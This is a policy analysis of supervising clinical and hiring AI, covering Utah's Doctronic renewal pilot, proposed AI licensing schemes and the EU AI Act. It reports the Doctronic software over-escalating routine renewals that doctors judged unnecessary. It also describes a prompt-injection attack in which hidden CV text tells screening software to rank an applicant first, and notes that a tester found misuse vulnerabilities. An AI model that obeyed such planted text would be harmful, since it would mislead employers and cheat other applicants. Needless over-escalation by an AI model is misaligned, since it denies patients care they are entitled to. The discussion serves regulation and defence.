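Even 1.2% is optimistic, because the calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2.4%. The calculation also assumes that the cases are independent, but Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle says in Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* that many patients return almost immediately for a second or third prescription. If the software gets one patient's history wrong, it may repeat the mistake on each of that patient's prescriptions, so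 250 prescriptions could provide less information than they would if each were for a different patient.

### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months of phase one. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

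A second doctor looked at those disputed cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary, so at least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Marginal Revolution's *Doc in a Box* (2026), a post on an economics blog, cites the 97% figure and calls the review "very reasonable".

The 91% figure is more useful. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had objected, and none of the renewals the first had approved, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it.

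Applied to 1,000 requests, the percentages give:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Software recommends renewal, first doctor agrees | 655 |
| First doctor wants more information, second approves | 43 |
| Neither doctor approves | 22 |
| Software escalates, doctor agrees | 193 |
| Software escalates, doctor thinks it overcautious | 87 |

Doctronic's results would have fallen short of Legion's 98% mark on either measure, although the two agreements may not count disagreements in the same way. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that the state had previously cited a higher figure from Doctronic, a match with doctors in more than 99% of cases.

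A disagreement is not necessarily a harmful error, since a doctor may want a blood test that turns out to be normal. After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy said in an update to its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page that nobody had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated the disagreements between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk". The harmful error rate is therefore probably well below 9%, but these results cannot establish how far below.

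Doctronic's own doctors reviewed each case using information the software had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a new kidney problem, or the software failed to ask about it, the doctor might approve the renewal for the same reason the software did. The caseworker who sees only a summary of the payslips has the same problem. High agreement can show that the software draws the same conclusions as doctors from the same facts, but not that it has collected the right facts.

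A third party that tried to misuse the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. Fierce Healthcare reports that the office has started an independent review of the trial. If the reviewers can consult patients' full records, they could find omissions that Doctronic's doctors could not see.

### The Medical Licensing Board's objection

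Eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state on 20 April 2026 to suspend the trial immediately. They said they had learned of it only after the system went live. They also argued that every renewal requires clinical reassessment, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose, check for side effects and interactions, and make sure the medicine still works. Patients who renew without reassessment could stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

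The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026). Its main reason was that a licensed doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the trial was "already operating safely at the standard of care". The board only advises the department, so it could not overrule the decision.

If the doctors' review is effective, that is a reasonable answer to a demand for immediate suspension, but not to the board's objection to phase three. Suppose the software makes a harmful error in 1% of renewals and a reviewing doctor catches 80% of them. Of every 10,000 renewals, 100 would contain a harmful error. Twenty of those errors would reach patients in phase one, and all 100 would in phase three. Doctors reviewing a 5–10% sample in phase three would find between four and eight of the errors, perhaps after the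 patient had finished a 30-day supply.

Sampling would also be slow to reveal that the software had become worse. If doctors reviewed 100 renewals a month, they would find about one harmful error at the original rate and about two if the rate doubled. It could take them many months to tell a real increase from chance.

The state said that phase three would begin only if the software proved safe in the first two phases. Patients in that phase would depend on the software's measured ability, so the state would have to defend phase three with results from the earlier phases. A perfect record in 1,250 cases would be respectable evidence, but Schedule B does not require one. Schedule B also provides for regular software updates but does not restart the count when Doctronic makes them.

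The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, supported the board. Writing for the college, Carney and Tipton urged the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence shows that they are safe, effective and equitable, with suitable oversight by doctors. This position would allow phase one to continue. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also objected to autonomous renewals.

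### Whether to require the health record

Critics also wanted the software to see the patient's health record, because Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has received but not why a doctor stopped one or what the latest blood test found. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options:

- **Option A:** require Doctronic to retrieve the record from another provider, or have the patient attend a free video appointment with a clinician, before the software could renew anything.
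- **Option B:** make Doctronic recommend these steps, but let patients decline and record their reasons.
- **Option C:** leave the terms unchanged.

The office chose option B. It reasoned that the list of medicines already excluded those for which a record matters most, and that doctors were still reviewing every renewal in phase one. It also argued that ordinary renewals often happen without a full record. In Utah, for example, a pharmacist may give a patient an emergency 30-day refill of a non-controlled medicine without the prescriber's approval. The office also expected the value of the trial's data to outweigh the remaining risk.

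The comparison with ordinary care is the best of these arguments. The board described what a doctor should do at each renewal, but according to the memorandum, covering doctors often approve requests from a queue with little individual review. If so, the software may ask more questions than the doctor it replaces. But the office admits that there is little national data on how carefully doctors review renewals. It also concedes that pharmacists and emergency doctors have information the software lacks, because they meet the patient, and that records matter most in long-term illness, which Doctronic's medicines mainly treat.

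The argument about the list of medicines is weaker. The office says the list excludes drugs requiring routine laboratory monitoring, but it includes metformin and statins, which the office gives elsewhere in the memorandum as examples of drugs for which blood tests matter. The argument from phase one also stops applying when that phase ends.

The office worried that option A would exclude people without a regular doctor, who make up 22.1% of Utah adults by one estimate. But these patients could have used the free video appointment instead, so option A would have turned away only those who could not provide a record and declined the appointment. That group is probably much smaller.

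For some medicines, the office proposed stricter conditions. Before renewing a blood thinner, the software would have to ask about signs of bleeding and refer any worrying answer to a doctor. The first renewal would last 30 days, the patient would have to see a doctor at about 90 days and twice a year afterwards, and current laboratory results would have to be on file. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat. Flecainide and butalbital, a headache medicine, have since come off Doctronic's list. Requiring laboratory results for particular drugs is easier to defend than requiring records in general, because it targets the information each decision needs.

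The memorandum also dealt with liability. Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months' fees. The office proposed deleting the first provision and lifting the cap for renewals in the trial. Michelle Mello of Stanford had called the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, in a commentary that TechTarget describes. The office now says that companies in its trials may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

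### What patients gain

Doctronic argues that its service improves access to medicine. It reports in its proposal that all but five Utah counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A renewal costs the patient $4, compared with $39 for a Doctronic video visit, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. The memorandum cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed. Doctronic's founders answered the board that "the status quo is the biggest risk", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic AI prescribing*.

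The estimate of deaths covers every reason for not taking a medicine, including cost and side effects. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting a prescription, but that share includes people who cannot afford the medicine, and a cheap renewal helps them only slightly. The benefit also depends on what each patient would have done otherwise. An imperfect renewal may help someone who would have run out of blood pressure tablets, but it may leave someone worse off if they would have seen a doctor and learned that their kidneys were failing.

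About three months into the trial, the office said it had no robust evidence of benefits because Doctronic would measure most of them in later phases. Some benefits may not appear until then, since the software saves doctors less time while they read every renewal. The state therefore has to decide whether to reduce review before it knows how much patients will gain from the change.

The software's caution also affects access. Doctors thought 31% of its escalations were unnecessary, and Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That could help patients, but the 91% agreement rate came from the more cautious version. A less cautious version would approve some harder cases, so Doctronic would need to measure agreement again.

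### Acne prescriptions and a draft law

In October 2026, Utah approved three more health trials, which could eventually let AI provide care plans and medicines without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026). The trials cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth. Outside evaluators will take part, according to *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026).

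The acne agreement with Nolla Health goes further than the renewal trials because the software makes a diagnosis and starts a new treatment. The software may treat only milder acne, with medicines applied to the skin. It must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or has severe acne. At first, two doctors must independently approve each prescription.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
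|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Renew about 190 common medicines | Renew psychiatric medicines | Diagnose and treat milder acne |
| Review before dispatch | First 250 prescriptions in each medicine group | First 250 requests | Hundreds of cases, two doctors each |
| Mark for moving on | Office approval; no figure in Schedule B | Above 98% agreement | At least 95% agreement and no missed hard stops |
| Review after dispatch | Every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests, with agreement above 99% | Weekly |
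| Later sampling | 5–10% a month | Monthly random sample | At least 10% a month |

Nolla's 95% mark is lower than Legion's, perhaps because doctors differ more about a new diagnosis and skin creams can do less harm. But under Nolla's rule, high agreement cannot make up for a missed hard stop. This rule protects patients only if enough of the first 300 should trigger a hard stop. If 20 should, and the software catches all 20, it could still miss about 14% of such patients in future. Planted test cases would provide more evidence without exposing anyone to harm, and the office says independent auditors will stress-test the safeguards.

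Nolla's agreement requires the company to report a severe adverse event to the state within 24 hours and return to full human review, so supervision can increase as well as decrease.

Doctronic was still in phase one after seven months. Its first term ended in October 2026, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the trial as still operating under a state agreement.

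On 24 November the office published a draft law on clinical AI for the 2027 legislative session. It defines meaningful review as a licensed clinician's evaluation of a specific output for a specific patient before the patient receives it, with authority to change or reject it. According to Nonalgorithmic, checking only a sample or checking afterwards would not count. Review by a clinician with too many cases, too little time or too little information would not count either.

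Under that definition, phases two and three of the Doctronic trial provide no meaningful review. Even phase one could fail to meet it if a doctor has too little information to judge the renewal. The draft would allow software to act without such review only under a temporary agreement with the state like Doctronic's. Whoever controls the software could then face a malpractice claim as a health care provider, and no agreement could waive that liability.

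## Proposals to license clinical AI

Utah approves clinical AI one company at a time. Some proposals would instead create a general licence that any developer could apply for. Tanner (2026), in *States split on regulating AI in medicine*, reports that state legislatures considered more than 280 AI bills affecting health care in the first half of 2026, and that 33 had become law by the end of July. She also quotes Brian Anderson, head of the Coalition for Health AI, who asked whether 95%, 80% or 70% accuracy is good enough for software that detects sepsis and said, "We don't know the answer to these questions."

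### Examinations and a residency

The FDA has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, mostly for narrow tasks. Bressman, Shachar and Stern (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, argue that device rules are a poor fit for generative models, which can do many different tasks. They suggest licensing such systems somewhat as states license doctors. Penn LDI, the University of Pennsylvania health-policy institute where Bressman is a fellow, summarises the steps:

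1. The system takes examinations on a predefined list of competencies.
2. It works under supervision in accredited health systems, as a newly qualified doctor does in a residency.
3. It receives a licence that specifies its functions, its patients and its degree of autonomy, with guidance on how clinicians should supervise each function.
4. Each hospital decides which of the licensed functions to allow, and can switch the system off if its results fall below set thresholds.
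5. Every year the system retakes an updated test for each competency, and the licensing board reviews its clinical results.

Bressman and colleagues would ideally give these decisions to a new federal board, but existing bodies could share the work. The FDA could assess systems before use, and state medical boards could investigate complaints and suspend licences.

The supervised pilot comes after the examinations, so supervision does not replace them. A restricted licence may require a clinician's oversight indefinitely, so a system can be licensed without being able to work alone. It is unclear from the summary whether a system must pass every competency separately.

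### A licence for the company

The Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, has written a model bill for state legislatures. Under the bill, a state would license companies as a new kind of health care provider that could treat patients through AI without a human involved in each case. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a physician's commentary, sets out the main terms of version 2.1, published in September. A new company gets a provisional licence for two years and graduates when its performance at least matches that of "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider". If the state has not decided on an application within 90 days, a company that swears it meets the requirements automatically gets a provisional licence.

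*The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, version 2.0, August 2026) requires an applicant to have malpractice insurance, a bond, a medical director and a plan for closing down safely. The applicant must also meet any safety and performance benchmarks that the state's licensing director has published. During the provisional period, the director may, but need not, require doctors to review a set number of cases. Even the "supervised" category requires only that a clinician be able to intervene, which falls short of meaningful review under Utah's draft law.

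The institute argues that delay also harms patients, because they already use unregulated health apps and wait too long for doctors. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions in 2026, but neither passed. ALEC, which circulates model bills among state legislators, has posted a draft *Clinical AI Services Act* but has not yet adopted it as official policy.

### Authority for one function

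The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' organisation, published its framework in October 2026. Nonalgorithmic quotes the framework's principle that clinical authority "should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". *AMA releases governance framework for agentic AI in healthcare* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework sets out four questions about which tasks an AI tool may perform, in which situations, and who is accountable.

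A footnote in the framework defines "licensure" as authorising a system "to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and not to practise medicine. In November the AMA adopted a policy against licensing AI as a physician. The two positions are compatible because a hospital could authorise software to adjust insulin doses without treating it as a doctor. The AMA cannot license anything, so a legislature, regulator or hospital would have to adopt the framework and set the pass marks.

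| | Bressman and colleagues | Cicero Institute | AMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must the developer show before any use? | Examination results for each listed competency | Insurance, a bond and any published benchmarks, or a sworn statement if the state misses its deadline | Evidence for the particular function |
| What may supervision replace? | The ability to work alone | Some evidence of performance, during the provisional period | Independent authority that the system has not earned |
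| Who decides? | Ideally a federal board, then each hospital | A state licensing director | Whoever adopts the framework |
| Who is liable? | Clinician and hospital at first, developer as autonomy grows | The licensed company | Each party for what it controls |

### The federal bill

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would let AI prescribe medicines without a human's approval. ABC News' *Bill Would Allow AI to Prescribe Drugs* (2025) reports that a system would need authorisation from the state and approval from the FDA. This rule is conjunctive because a system needs both, but the bill lets the state and the FDA choose the tests. Representative David Schweikert introduced the bill, which went to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce in January 2025. It will lapse in January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes first.

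Even if the federal bill passed, some companies with a Cicero licence would lack the second approval, because the model bill has a class of licence for services that do not rely on FDA clearance.

### A system that misses emergencies

Suppose a company offers a chat service that diagnoses and treats patients. In an invented test of 1,000 patients, 20 have an emergency such as a heart attack or stroke. The service is correct for 95% of the other 980, compared with 90% for a doctor. But it recognises only 12 of the 20 emergencies, while the doctor recognises 19. Overall, the service is correct for 943 patients and the doctor for 901.

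Under Bressman and colleagues' design, this system would fail the examination if recognising emergencies has its own pass mark. If the board averages the scores instead, the system would go on to the pilot. Among 500 similar patients, about ten would have emergencies, and the system would almost certainly miss at least one, which a supervising clinician could notice. But in a clinic for routine follow-ups, perhaps one patient in 500 would have an emergency. The system would have a 60% chance of recognising that case, and its weakness would then stay hidden. A board that found the weakness could still license the system for patients whom a nurse has already checked.

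Under the Cicero bill, the company might not need a licence. If the service only suggests a diagnosis and leaves the patient to decide what to do, it counts as advisory, and version 2.0 exempts advisory AI for preventive, chronic and non-critical conditions. The company could therefore market it for minor complaints, but a patient having a heart attack may mistake it for indigestion. The bill classifies a condition by the information reasonably available at the time, which is fair to a careful provider, but this system cannot reliably tell which category a patient belongs in.

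The exemption also sets a lower expectation for users than it once did. The bill before the Iowa Legislature defined advisory AI as software whose user is expected to review its suggestions in each encounter. In Version 2.0, the user is expected only to "determine how to proceed".

If the service treats patients itself, it needs a licence, which the director could refuse if the state had a benchmark for recognising emergencies. Creating that benchmark could be difficult because a standard that adds a material barrier to entry needs six votes on a nine-member advisory board, so any four members could block it. The board has four health professionals, one public representative, and four experts in fields such as AI, ethics and patient safety. The director must also show that the standard is the least restrictive way to address the risk.

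Without it, the system could start work. At 100 patients a day, it would see about 180 emergencies in 90 days and miss 72 of them, while doctors would miss nine. The director could cap the number of patients, but the company could exceed the cap for consenting patients whom a doctor certifies as high-need. These include people with several chronic illnesses, who are more likely than most to have an emergency.

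Version 2.0 counts a failure to escalate as an adverse event. The company must report such events, and the director can suspend its licence. That would probably stop the system eventually, if somebody connected a patient's stroke with the earlier chat.

An approver following the AMA's framework could authorise the system to diagnose but not to decide who needs urgent care. It could then help after a nurse had ruled out an emergency, but could not be the patient's first contact. The result depends on how the approver defines the function. A rash may be an allergy or a sign of meningitis, so software authorised to diagnose rashes must recognise emergencies even if nobody lists that as a separate task.

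The federal bill would stop the system only if the state or the FDA tested for this weakness, as the FDA is considering.

The company could offer a doctor's review instead of fixing the system. For this weakness, review is a poor substitute unless the doctor reads each case immediately. A review two hours later may be too late to treat a stroke, and the doctor may see only the answers to the questions the system asked.

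### Who pays for a mistake

Bressman and colleagues propose holding the supervising clinician and the hospital liable for a system's errors if the system has a restricted licence or the function is high-risk. Developers would become liable as their systems gained autonomy, for instance in lower-risk functions. This would give supervisors a strong reason to check the system's work carefully, but it would also give a developer a reason to keep a nominal supervisor, because removing her would make the developer liable.

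Under the Cicero bill, the company would owe the man the same kind of duty as a human provider would. Version 2.0 requires insurance comparable to a human specialist's, such as $1 million per incident and $3 million in total. Under the bill, the amount should reflect the number of patients. This matters because software can repeat one mistake in every similar case. At 100 patients a day, the system in the example would miss five or six emergencies a week, so claims from a few weeks could exceed $3 million.

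During the provisional period, the bill also caps a company's liability for non-economic losses, such as pain and grief, if the company substantially complies with the law. The cap does not apply to gross negligence, recklessness or wilful misconduct, and damages for lost earnings stay uncapped. The cap would therefore most affect the families of children and retired people, who have little or no income to lose. The medical director would not be liable merely for holding that position.

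The AMA released a brief on 29 October that bases liability on each party's authority, access to information and ability to prevent harm. In Nonalgorithmic's summary, developers are responsible for what they build, health systems for how they use it, and doctors for the judgement they can "meaningfully exercise". A doctor might share the blame if they had the man's full record in time, but might not if they saw only the system's summary.

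The AMA's approach comes closest to holding each party liable for the errors it could have prevented. It could be harder on the family, who may face three defendants that each blame the others, whereas the Cicero bill gives them one obvious company to sue.

### Objections and replies

A system may pass an examination and still be unsafe with patients. Examination questions usually supply the important facts, but a patient may not mention chest pain unless asked. IDx-DR detected a smaller share of cases in clinics than in laboratory data. Bressman and colleagues can reply that this is why their design includes a pilot, as medical training does. The objection is also weaker when an approver uses the examination to exclude systems, because software that misses a heart attack in a clearly written case is unlikely to recognise one in a confused conversation.

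After an update, the system in use may no longer be the one that passed. If a developer changes its product every month, a yearly test covers one version in twelve. Under version 2.0 of the Cicero bill, a company must keep an unalterable record of each version for two years, so that investigators can reconstruct how that version treated a patient. But the duty excludes components the company cannot access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, so the record could omit the part most likely to have changed the diagnosis.

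Software is easier to re-examine than a doctor because it can retake an examination overnight. A licensing board could therefore require a new test after every update, with fresh questions so that developers cannot train the system on the old ones. Repeating the supervised pilot would take much longer, so the board would also need a rule for which changes require one.

Critics of the Cicero bill can object that an automatic licence removes the minimum competency requirement, because an official's delay is no evidence that a system can recognise strokes. The bill's supporters reply that, without a deadline, a hostile or understaffed agency could block a good system by never deciding. They can also point to the safeguards in version 2.0. A company representative must swear under penalty of perjury that the company meets the safety requirements, and the automatic licence lasts at most 90 days.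 The director can end it sooner by issuing a decision.

The supporters are right that applicants need a remedy for delay. But if the state never set a requirement for recognising emergencies, a company could truthfully swear that it met every requirement without having tested whether its system could recognise them. The safer remedy would be an automatic licence that requires a doctor to approve each decision before it takes effect. The company could start work and collect evidence, and a missed deadline would not remove the only check on the system's ability.

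Another objection is that a doctors' organisation may favour required supervision even when it adds little safety, because it creates paid work for doctors and limits competition. The Cicero bill says that oversight should not protect "the economic interests of traditional healthcare professions". A resolution put to the AMA in 2026 gives critics some grounds for suspicion. It sought model laws against using AI in place of a physician to prescribe or manage care, and against independent licences for AI.

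The AMA can reply that its interest does not make its safety arguments wrong, and that AI companies have interests too. Nonalgorithmic points out that the Cicero bill's damages cap, two-thirds vote and insurance provisions benefit those companies. It is fairer to judge either side by whether it says what evidence would change its position. The AMA's October principle would let a system earn more authority by performing well, but the laws sought in the resolution would keep AI from replacing a physician however well it performed.

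## The EU AI Act: accuracy and human oversight as separate duties

Most of the American licensing proposals are still drafts, but the European Union adopted a general law on AI, the AI Act, in 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, credit assessment, education and policing. The company that puts such a system on the market is its provider, and the employer or bank that uses it is its deployer.

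Under the Act, a high-risk system must meet separate requirements for accuracy and human oversight. But the Act sets no minimum figure for accuracy, which leaves room to argue that a well-supervised system need not be as accurate.

### How the requirements add up

In the European Commission's online edition of the Act, Article 8 obliges high-risk systems to comply with a whole set of requirements. Three of them bear most on the choice between ability and supervision:

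- **Risk management.** Under Article 9, the provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them, and test the system before selling it. The remaining risk, from each hazard and overall, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".
- **Human oversight.** Under Article 14, people must be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. That includes understanding its limits, staying aware of automation bias, overriding its output and stopping it.
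- **Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.** Under Article 15, the system must achieve an "appropriate level" of all three throughout its life. Robustness means coping with errors and faults. The provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use.

A provider must meet both the human oversight duty in Article 14 and the accuracy duty in Article 15. Near-perfect accuracy does not remove the need for oversight, nor does adding a stop button help satisfy the accuracy duty. Oversight under Article 14 is meant to address, in particular, risks that "persist despite the application of other requirements", which implies that the provider has also met those other requirements.

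Article 15 requires some protections that a human supervisor could not provide. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in white text on a white page, telling the screening software to rank her first. The recruiter would see an ordinary CV with a high score, so only the software's own defences could stop this. The provider must include measures against such inputs where appropriate.

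Providers of systems that keep learning after sale must also address feedback loops, in which the systems' biased outputs influence their later inputs. If recruiters accept the software's wrong rejections and the software learns from those decisions, poor oversight makes it less accurate.

### What "appropriate" leaves open

A hypothetical company sells a chain of care homes software for screening job applications. Of 10,000 applicants, 3,000 are qualified, and 300 of those have taken a career break to look after children or relatives. The software wrongly rejects 90 (30%) of the qualified applicants with a career break and 216 (8%) of the other qualified applicants. The company proposes that a recruiter read every rejected application.

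Article 15 gives no figure to judge that 30% against. It only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds defined in advance, but lets them choose ones that suit the system's intended purpose. Providers of hiring software also assess their own compliance before sale, without an outside body. The company selling the software therefore makes the first decision about what is appropriate, though the authorities can challenge it later.

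The company can make a respectable argument from the Act's text that a lower level of accuracy may be appropriate if a recruiter reads every rejection before it takes effect, because the software's errors can still be corrected at that point. Article 8 requires a provider to take account of the system's intended purpose and its risk management when meeting the requirements. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) quote the Act's definition of intended purpose, which includes "the specific context and conditions of use". Article 9 also calls for "an appropriate balance" in implementing the requirements together.

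Some official advice links the checks a system needs to the degree of human oversight. AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, advises in a guide to human oversight that the less control a person has over a system, the more demanding its verification and governance should be. The company would like to apply this reasoning in reverse, so that more human control would allow less demanding verification and governance.

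There are two good replies to the argument that human review can make up for weak software. First, Article 15 requires the provider to design and develop the system to achieve the appropriate level of accuracy, which makes accuracy a property of the software. If enough review could lower that level to nothing, the requirement would have no effect. Second, the definition of intended purpose also covers sales material, so a company that advertises "read only the top 20 candidates" can hardly justify weak software by assuming that recruiters will read all the rejections.

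The EDPS suggests that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should presume that the system is acting autonomously and apply effective oversight. A provider could set its accuracy target on the same presumption, so that the software is accurate enough for a recruiter who usually accepts its recommendations.

The AI Act seems best read as allowing oversight to influence how much accuracy is appropriate, but not to excuse a provider from achieving that level. No court has tested this interpretation. The European Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

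Even on the company's reading, the recruiter would have to reverse 66 of the 90 wrongful rejections of people with career breaks, or 73%, to bring that group's wrongful rejection rate down from 30% to 8%. If she reverses the same share for other applicants, their rate falls too, to about 2%, and people with career breaks would still be nearly four times as likely to be wrongly rejected. Review that works equally well for everyone reduces errors but leaves the relative disadvantage unchanged, and most people who take such breaks are women. The company's overall figure, about 10% of qualified applicants wrongly rejected, would not show the difference between the two groups.

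### Design before warnings

Article 9(5) also requires providers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". If retraining the software on more CVs with career breaks would cut the 30% to 10%, the company should do that even if the recruiter is excellent. Protective measures come next, for risks that design cannot eliminate. The provider must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

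ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, has the same three steps. The table applies them to the hiring software and to a pump that delivers drugs into a vein.

| Step | Hiring software | Drug pump |
|---|---|---|
| Safer design | Retrain the software so that it stops treating a career break as inexperience | Shape the connector so that the wrong tube will not fit |
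| Protective measures | Send rejected applicants with career breaks to a recruiter | Sound an alarm when the flow is too fast |
| Information and training | Tell employers about the higher error rate and train recruiters to look for it | Put a warning on the pump and train nurses |

ISO 14971 expressly puts the steps in order of priority. The AI Act does not, but its second step concerns risks "that cannot be eliminated", so a provider has to try elimination first. Human oversight can fall under more than one step. The recruiter's review is a protective measure, while explaining the software's weaknesses to her is information and training. A provider can also make her review easier through the software's design, for instance by showing which part of a CV led to a rejection.

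The steps are in this order because each depends more on people than the one before. A connector that does not fit the wrong port protects the patient even if the nurse is exhausted. An alarm works only if somebody hears it and responds, and a label works only if the nurse has read it, remembers it, and has time to act on it.

American product liability law reached a similar position. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability (1998), a summary of the law that many courts consult, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a significant risk must do so rather than rely on a warning, because users may never see the warning, may be inattentive, or may have little motive to follow it. The Restatement rejects an older approach under which a seller could assume that users would heed a warning, so a product that was safe when they did so was not defective.

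The Texas Supreme Court applied that principle the same year in *Uniroyal Goodrich Tire Co. v. Martinez*. A mechanic had tried to fit a 16-inch tyre to a 16.5-inch rim, and the tyre exploded. Its label warned against this, with a picture of a worker being thrown into the air. The court still upheld a finding that the tyre was defective, because there was evidence that the manufacturer could have used a safer design.

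The priority of design has limits, because some hazards are essential to a product's function, as sharpness is to a scalpel. If a device's remaining risk is too high and no further control is practicable, ISO 14971 lets the manufacturer weigh that risk against the medical benefit. In US design cases, a claimant usually has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, and the cost of that alternative is a factor. The AI Act's phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost, but Article 9(3) limits risk management to risks that a provider can "reasonably" mitigate through design, development or information. A small company could cite that word to resist an extremely expensive redesign.

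A redesign can also do harm. If the hiring company hid all employment dates from its software, the software could no longer penalise career breaks, but it also couldn't check whether a nurse had worked in the past ten years. A recruiter who asks the applicant about the gap might be the better control.

### Where a human role does lighten the law

Human involvement can take a system out of the high-risk category altogether. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses if it poses no significant risk of harm, including because it does not materially influence a decision. The system must fit at least one of four descriptions, illustrated here with hiring:

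- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as converting CVs to a common format.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a recruiter's finished assessment.
- It detects departures from earlier patterns of decisions, for example by pointing out that a recruiter has begun scoring applicants more harshly, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed assessment without proper human review.
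- It does preparatory work, such as translating applicants' certificates.

A system that profiles people always stays high-risk. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal characteristics, such as someone's likely performance at work, so the care-home software would almost certainly count. It would stay high-risk even if a recruiter read every application.

The exemption therefore depends on how small a part the software plays, and a human check does not exempt an influential system. This is stricter than the US exemption for clinical decision support, which depends partly on a doctor being able to review the basis for the advice. Under the EU rule, the provider first judges for itself whether its system is exempt. If it decides that the system is, it must document why before selling it, and register the system.

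According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidelines prevent companies from avoiding the high-risk rules by dividing one influential system into several modest ones. Connected systems are assessed as a whole if their joint output materially influences a decision about someone. A scoring module that feeds a ranking module could therefore not stay outside the high-risk rules, though a CV converter could if it is genuinely separable.

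In 2026 the EU added a different kind of relief for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. The amendment, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements, including those on accuracy and oversight, where the product law gives equal or better protection and the overall level of protection does not fall. As with the FAA's equivalent-safety findings, something else must provide the missing protection. Here it is another legal requirement, so a provider could not offer a supervisor instead.

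### Two people for a face match

The Act does not set the amount of human review for most systems, but it does for remote biometric identification, such as picking faces out of a crowd by comparing them with a database. Under Article 14(5), a deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. This sets the review share in the residual error formula at 100%.

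Suppose a stadium may lawfully use such a system to find banned fans, and one evening it wrongly flags 50 visitors. If each guard wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, relying on one guard would result in ten innocent people being stopped. Requiring two guards to agree would reduce that to two, if their mistakes were unrelated. But more banned fans would be missed: if each guard wrongly rejects 10% of true matches, the two-guard rule would reject 19% of them.

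A second guard helps less if both guards make the same mistakes, for instance because they look at the same blurred photograph. The Act does not set a catch rate for either guard, and the system must still meet the accuracy requirement.

The two-person rule also does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum, where it might matter most, if EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. Police may have good reason to want a quick decision, for example when a system matches someone to an armed suspect. But a wrong match can lead to an arrest, and the exemption does not require another check in place of the second person.

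### Green's objection to oversight policies

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that they wrongly assume people can catch an algorithm's errors. Research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that they can. Green also argued that the policies make matters worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency can adopt an algorithm it could not otherwise defend by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When the algorithm fails, that official takes the blame instead of the agency and vendor who chose the system.

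The EDPS gives two examples. From 2017, police in Durham, England, used software to rate suspects' risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision about each suspect but frequently followed the software. In 2020, the English exams regulator used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group with no power to change how the algorithm was applied.

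Green proposes that what he calls institutional oversight replace human oversight as the main safeguard. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and provide evidence that any human oversight it proposes works. The public would then review that justification through a democratic process, and the agency could not adopt the algorithm without approval.

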